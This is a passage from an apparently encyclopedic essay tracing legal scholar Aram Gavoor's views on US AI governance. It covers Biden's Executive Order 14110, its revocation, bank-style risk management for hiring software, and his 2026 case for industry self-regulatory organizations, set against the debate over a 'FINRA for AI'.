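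ChatGPT's opacity also mattered little. The government tried to distance itself from the chatbot's answers, but the judge attributed them to the officials who had chosen the tool and written the question. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026), a lawyer who writes about agencies' use of AI, observed that the exchange with ChatGPT gave the challengers unusually direct evidence of a discriminatory motive. Ascher advised agencies to use chatbots only where responsible officials can check the work. The case supports Gavoor's view that a lawsuit over the record can expose an agency's use of AI, but it is not an example of courts regulating AI through remands.

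### Congress and the Biden order

By 2023 the success of ChatGPT had made commercial AI a major political issue, and Gavoor began writing about how the government should regulate it. On May 16, two Senate committees held hearings on AI, which he compared five days later in The Hill's *A tale of two AI futures*. At one, senators from both parties discussed regulating private companies with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and seemed open to creating a powerful new agency. At the other, Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor who had worked on the 2020 report about agencies' use of AI, testified that the government was far behind industry in expertise. Gavoor asked how an agency could regulate AI when the government knew too little about using it responsibly.

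He accepted that the market alone would not solve the problems AI might cause. If Congress wanted a regulator, he preferred a new agency, because he thought giving more power to the FTC, his opponent in the fee waiver case, would make the issue more partisan. Congress would have to state the new agency's powers expressly, since the Supreme Court might soon end Chevron deference. He also recommended narrow laws and a "biannual" reauthorization requirement, probably meaning every two years. The reauthorization requirement would be difficult to meet because, as he noted, Congress seldom passes laws on the same subject in quick succession.

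President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which was about 20,000 words long, on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. It also told agencies to write guidelines for testing AI, protect civil rights and privacy, and hire more AI experts, among many other tasks.

Gavoor responded nine days later in a commentary, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He raised six concerns:

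- The order covered so much that the White House could give agencies only minimal oversight.
- Its requirements would "hit the AI industry like a battering ram" and slow innovation at the major companies.
- Newer companies, which had not had a say in the order, would find it harder to enter the market.
- Agencies would claim authority over the same conduct. He thought that if the White House had to choose what to oversee, it should choose this.
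- The government did not have enough AI experts, and new PhDs could earn $800,000 a year in industry.
- Courts might stop agencies from using old statutes for new purposes, because of the major questions doctrine and the possible end of Chevron deference.

He still wanted some regulation. A laissez-faire approach "likely won't work", he wrote, but he thought the order was "a lot".

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, defended the reporting requirement in January 2024, saying the government needed to know that AI systems were safe before companies released them. The requirement was narrower than Gavoor's comparison to a battering ram suggests. For general-purpose models, it applied only above 10^26 computing operations in training, more than any known model had used at the time, so most newcomers would have had nothing to report. Gavoor's concerns about coordination and staffing were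 more serious because they affected the whole order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, leaving little time to test them.

Gavoor has also helped train federal employees on AI, which may slightly ease the shortage of expertise he described. He moderated a webinar on AI regulation with three speakers, whose remarks appear in The Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*.

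### Bank methods for hiring software

In 2024 Gavoor returned to the problem of bias, this time in private companies. His article with Keith Sonderling, which GW Law lists as "A New Approach to Measuring AI Bias in Human Resources Functions: Model Risk Management", applies a method from banking to the software employers use in hiring. From 2020 to 2024 Sonderling was a commissioner of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. Gavoor and Teperdjian had cited him in 2021 on employers that use AI to hide job advertisements from certain groups.

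Banks rely on models to approve loans and estimate losses. In 2011 federal banking regulators issued detailed guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. A bank lists its models and records each one's purpose, data and limits. People who did not build the model test it before the bank relies on it. The bank then keeps comparing the model's predictions with actual results.

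An employer could do much the same with software that screens resumes. Suppose it selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interviews. The women's selection rate is 60% of the men's, which is below the 80% that federal guidelines use as a warning sign of discrimination. A reviewer from outside the hiring team would look for the cause, perhaps a preference for words men use more often, as happened at Amazon. The employer would then fix the software or stop using it, and test it again after every update.

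This method can detect bias even when nobody can explain how the software made a particular decision. Regular testing also helps with systems that change after they are introduced, which had worried Gavoor in 2021. But banks have stronger reasons than most employers to test properly. Government examiners can inspect their models, and a bank can lose money when a model is wrong. Most employers have no regular examiner, and much of the harm from a biased hiring tool falls on rejected applicants, who may never find out why they were rejected.

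## Changing federal AI policy and the case for self-regulation, late 2024 to 2026

On October 24, 2024, the Biden administration released a national security memorandum on AI, which Executive Order 14110 had required. The memorandum directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models, and a companion document listed forbidden uses. Gavoor was at the National War College when Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, presented the memorandum. The next day, Gavoor discussed it with Kevin Frazier, a researcher at the University of Texas, on the podcast of Lawfare, a national security law site.

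In *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024), Gavoor pointed out that no federal statute regulated AI directly, so most policy came from presidents. He thought much of the memo would survive the coming election, except perhaps its civil rights provisions, which divided the parties. If the presidency changed parties, he expected the new administration to rescind a lot in its first two weeks.

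Gavoor called the plan to streamline government purchasing "the sleeper in all of this". The government had funded earlier military technologies such as stealth aircraft, but private companies had led AI development, and agencies now had to buy it from them. A missile might keep the same hardware for years but need new software every month. Ordinary purchasing rules are too slow for that because they are designed for competition and thoroughness. He also saw a risk that loosening them could leave the government dependent on a couple of suppliers, which would make it harder for smaller companies to compete.

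He had been teaching this subject to officials, running the procurement third of the government's 2024 AI training series with a colleague. When someone in an audience of about 1,400 asked how accurate AI needed to be, Gavoor said it depended on the use. A hurricane forecast 5% better than the best existing one would be very welcome, but a system defending an aircraft carrier group must not mistake a passing airliner for a target.

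The memo also made the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department unit that tested advanced models, the industry's main contact in government. Gavoor asked whether the institute was becoming a regulator without authority from Congress, at a time when the Supreme Court was skeptical of agencies doing this. He described the federal AI body he had proposed in 2023 as advisory, with "relatively weak powers".

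### The revocation of the Biden order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Gavoor returned to the podcast that week for Frazier, Gavoor and Patja's *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot* (2025). He described the revocation as a return to the policy in place when Trump left office in 2021, in particular the December 2020 order that required agencies to list their AI uses. Biden had kept that order and built on it. Gavoor thought Biden had then used AI policy to pursue other goals, such as clean energy, and he called the earlier approach the "non-politicized version of AI". With fewer rules, he said, companies could spend more on innovation and less on compliance.

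This description is surprising, because he had warned in his first article on AI that biased systems could lead agencies to break discrimination law. He may see a difference between obeying that law and using AI to promote equity. In the 2024 interview, he had called it "tautological" to tell agencies to comply with civil rights laws, which already bound them. But an agency can't know whether its software complies unless somebody tests it, and Biden's budget office had told agencies to do such testing.

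Several of his predictions were good. He guessed that the new administration would either shrink and redirect the AI Safety Institute or abolish it. The administration restructured it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned federal attention from AI safety to security, as Liu (2026) recounted in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. He also expected more executive orders on AI and predicted that officials leaving the Biden administration would take their ideas to Democratic states and make state regulation the next area of dispute.

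Gavoor was too hopeful about Congress. An immigration detention bill that had been impossible to pass for years was about to pass in Trump's first week, and he took this as a sign of "a total willingness" to act on AI, which was less controversial. By the following year, he was calling Congress "slow and factional".

### "Governing AI Without Agencies"

That description comes from Gavoor's *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), a working paper about how the United States can govern AI companies when its public institutions are unlikely to do it well. He expected soft law, meaning standards, codes and commitments that shape conduct without binding legislation, to become a primary method in the near term. He was thinking especially of self-regulatory organizations (SROs), private industry bodies that write rules for their members, audit those members and can impose sanctions.

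He made this forecast because Congress rarely acts, court rulings have weakened agencies, AI policy varies from one president to the next, and the states are passing differing laws. The paper's abstract describes the court rulings but names only *Chevron*. The descriptions match three Supreme Court decisions from the summer of 2024, all of which Gavoor had mentioned in his first interview with Frazier.

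*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the Chevron deference that agencies could have relied on when applying old statutes to AI. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, the Supreme Court held that the six-year limit for suing over a regulation starts when the regulation first injures the plaintiff, not when the agency issues it. A company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge an AI rule from 2027. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seeks civil fines. The commission now has to bring those cases in court instead of before its own judges, and companies can make the same argument against other agencies.

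Congress could avoid much of the first problem by giving an AI regulator clear powers, so Gavoor's case against relying on agencies depends heavily on his low expectations of Congress. Agencies also have more power over AI companies than his title suggests. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The episode supports Gavoor's complaint that executive policy is unpredictable, but also shows that the executive branch can act quickly and forcefully under existing law.

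Gavoor used the term "self-regulatory optionality" for the range of bodies an industry can choose from. The weakest only issue voluntary codes, which a company can sign and then ignore. Standards bodies go further by agreeing on technical methods, such as how to test a model. The strongest have enforceable rulebooks, audits and penalties. Their power comes from things companies want to keep, such as membership, a certificate customers trust, and access to a market.

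Antitrust law is the main legal limit on self-regulation, because the AI labs taking part are competitors. If they agree to hold back a type of model until they can test it safely, they have agreed to sell less. According to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, such agreements are usually illegal per se, which means a court does not consider whether they did any good. Some Supreme Court opinions allow a more lenient test, the rule of reason, for professional standards, but the justification must still be a benefit to competition, so a safety benefit alone may not be enough. Felstead (2025) identified further risks in sharing information and dividing up markets, and warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter labs even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

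Gavoor's safeguards include transparent procedures, due process for members and careful limits on the information members share. Labs might, for example, tell each other how a model got around a safety filter, but not when they plan to release their next model or what they will charge for it.

He used frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as a case study of why companies would accept such a body. His argument was economic. In a passage that City Journal quoted, he wrote that when an industry regulates itself effectively, "the threat of external regulation correspondingly diminishes". This is plausible, but it conflicts with his premises, because a lab has little federal regulation to fear if Congress is slow and agencies are weak. For now, most of the pressure would have to come from the states and from customers. A lab could also free-ride by ignoring the rules and still benefit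 if the others' good behavior keeps legislators away.

The federal government could supply some of the missing pressure. Gavoor proposed that it first link its purchasing to benchmarks, so that labs that met the industry's standards would have a better chance of winning contracts. Later, Congress could turn standards that had worked into law. Unlike a private standard alone, that law could preempt, or displace, conflicting or excessive state laws.

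The plan's weakness is that it relies on the two institutions he distrusts. A president can drop purchasing benchmarks as easily as Trump dropped the Biden order, and only Congress can make them permanent. An executive order is also a poor substitute for legislation in preempting state law. Trump issued one against state AI laws in December 2025, but in *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn expected it to have little practical effect in the short and medium term and advised companies to assume that states would keep legislating.

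### When a lab fails an audit

Suppose six labs form an SRO and agree to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The SRO's auditors discover that one lab released a model after skipping half the tests.

Before Congress gives the SRO any legal force, the SRO can tell the lab to finish the tests, publish the auditors' findings and suspend the lab's certificate. If federal agencies prefer certified models, the lab may lose government contracts. As a last resort, the SRO can expel the lab. But the lab can also resign and keep selling the model to customers who don't care about the certificate. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI models after training, described this as the defining weakness of voluntary bodies, because they cannot reach a company that stays out or someone who modifies a model that is free to download.

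The labs already have a body, the Frontier Model Forum, that coordinates risk management among its members. According to an article in Lawfare, every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, but membership was voluntary and the forum had no statutory authority or government oversight.

The other five labs might go further and try to persuade cloud companies not to host the untested model. A court could see that as a boycott of a competitor. Even an expulsion might lead to a lawsuit if the lab claimed its rivals had used safety as an excuse to hurt its business. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange after it made its members cut off a Texas securities dealer's private wires without telling him why or giving him a hearing. A fair hearing before neutral judges would therefore protect the SRO as well as the lab it was punishing.

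With a statute, the lab could no longer escape by resigning. Thomas, a Harvard Law graduate who once worked in the White House budget office, has described how such a system might work. Membership would be compulsory for any developer of a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in the Biden order. The SRO's staff would first try to agree on a remedy with the lab. If that failed, the case would go to formal adjudication, and the lab could appeal to the SRO's board, then to a supervising federal agency and finally to a court. The SRO could order more tests or closer monitoring, while the agency could impose large fines and suspend models already in use. The statute would also create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety.

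Thomas also suggested an intermediate stage, in which the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among labs that would be exempt from antitrust liability. CAISI would approve the group's testing guidelines, and agencies would buy only from companies that followed them. Thomas doesn't mention Gavoor, but the plan resembles his purchasing benchmarks and deals with his main legal obstacle without waiting for Congress.

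### Praise and the debate over a FINRA for AI

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, called Gavoor's paper a "magnum opus" and said every technology executive needed to read it. The magazine compared the strongest form of self-regulation to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization that oversees US securities brokers under the SEC's supervision, and imagined a similar authority for digital technology. It also said Gavoor was offering the industry something close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The magazine meant this as praise, but people who worry that AI companies would use self-regulation to avoid real oversight could quote it against him.

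In 2026 the idea of a FINRA for AI gained much more powerful supporters. Thomas proposed one in April, and Google published its own version in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a standards body with federal supervision. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a frontier AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The *Washington Examiner* also published a defense of the idea, *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), although it had run an article calling for the abolition of self-regulatory organizations a year earlier.

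The critics in this debate responded to these proposals or to private regulation in general, and none named Gavoor. Most had in mind a compulsory body with federal backing, which could come only at the end of his plan. Some of their objections still apply to his plan.

One objection is that the industry would control its own regulator. A writer in The Dispatch recalled that credit rating agencies gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis, and argued that private governance mostly acts after the harm is done. Gavoor's audits could answer the objection about timing if they took place before a model's release. Industry control is harder for him to address, because the safeguards in his abstract are about procedure and information, and a body can follow fair procedures while enforcing rules that its members wrote to suit themselves. Thomas tried to solve this problem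 with a board on which independent members would outnumber those from industry, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10.

Illinois chose a different solution in July 2026, when it became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Lawfare (2026). Auditors under that law have legal backing without an SRO. The law is also evidence against Gavoor's forecast, because a legislature made binding rules while the industry's SRO was still only a proposal. His forecast has been more accurate at the federal level so far. The order Trump signed in June 2026 only asked developers to submit certain advanced models for voluntary review, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

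Frazier, who had interviewed Gavoor twice, raised a due process problem in an August essay for the Cato Institute (2026). In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion can put a broker out of business. An AI body that could block a model's release would have similar power, so courts would probably insist on government review of its decisions. But each new layer of review would make the body slower and more like an ordinary agency, and speed was supposed to be its advantage. Frazier noted that the SEC originally left most of the work to the stock exchanges but gained much more control over them in 1975.

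He preferred several smaller bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biological risks, each under an agency that already knew the field. Private experts would write standards and run tests, while the government would either make decisions to punish a lab or block a model, or review them before they took effect. Gavoor's concern for due process suggests he saw part of this problem. His plan also postpones it, since a voluntary body has much less power to hurt anyone, though being voluntary also gives it the weaknesses of the SRO in the example.

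Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, had a more basic objection. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argued that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law, but its officials are not appointed in the way the Constitution requires for people who exercise executive power. His organization has made the same argument in a pending case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the courts agree, Congress could not simply give an AI industry body FINRA's powers.

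Gavoor's plan might survive such a ruling better than the others. A purely private club needs no federal officers, and neither does a purchasing benchmark that government officials apply. When Congress eventually turned the standards into law, it could have a federal agency enforce them. That would satisfy Morgan's objection but bring back the agencies Gavoor wanted to do without.

### From White House coordination to private bodies

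In 2021 Gavoor wanted two White House offices, including OIRA, to oversee the federal government's own AI systems. His later proposal, for a private SRO to oversee companies that build AI, such as OpenAI, is not a complete reversal because it covers a different group. Both times he was also looking for oversight that could start without Congress.

He changed his mind more clearly about who should regulate companies. In May 2023 he preferred a new federal agency, if Congress wanted a regulator at all. By October 2024 he was emphasizing that it should be weak, and in 2026 he gave the leading role to industry. Between the first and last proposals, the Supreme Court issued its 2024 decisions and the Biden order was revoked. These events probably explain much of the change, because Gavoor cited weaker agencies and unstable presidential policy as reasons for self-regulation. But he did not mention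 his earlier proposals in his abstract or say in either interview that he had changed his mind.
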